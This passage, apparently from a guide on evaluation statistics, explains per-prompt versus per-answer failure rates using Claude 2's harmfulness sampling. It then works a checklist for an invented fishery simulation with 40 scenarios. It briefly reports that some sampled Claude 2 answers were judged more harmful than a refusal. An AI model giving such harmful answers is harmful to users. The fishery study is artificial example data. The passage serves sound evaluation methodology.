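The report on Anthropic's Claude 2 shows why the two numbers need the same unit. The company sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, and for four prompts at least one answer was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That supports a rate per prompt, with an exact interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. A rate per answer would better reflect what users receive, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640 sampled.

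The table below fills in a short checklist for an invented study of a fishery, with 40 scenarios run three times each. The fishery collapsed in 2 of the 120 runs, both in the same scenario, so the runs may not be independent. If they were, the 95% upper bound on the collapse rate would be 5.2%, well below the tolerable rate of 10%. Counting scenarios instead gives 1 of 40, and a 95% upper bound of 11.3% on the share of similar scenarios that would collapse at least once in three runs. The collapse rate per run cannot be higher than that share, so 11.3% is a safe upper bound on that rate as well.

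| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Fish stock below 5 tons before the end of month 12 |
| Exposure and tolerable rate | One twelve-month season; 10%, chosen before the first run |
| Model and settings | One model, exact version named, temperature 1 |
| Scenarios | 40, drawn at random from a list of 400 |
| Runs | 3 per scenario, 120 in total, each with new random draws |
| Independent unit | Scenario |
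| Counts | 2 collapses, 118 survivals, 0 unreadable runs |
| Location of failures | Both in one scenario |
| Observed rate | 1.7%; exact 95% interval 0.2% to 5.9% if runs are independent |
| Correlation within scenarios | About 0.5, a rough estimate; 120 runs are worth about 60 |
| 95% upper bound | 5.2% if runs are independent; 11.3% by scenario |
| Stopping rule | 120 runs fixed in advance, no early checks |
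| Outcome check | Stock read directly from the program; both collapses and 20 random survivals read in full |
| Positive control | A model instructed to be greedy collapsed in 19 of 20 runs |
| Conclusion | The study does not establish that the collapse rate is below 10% |
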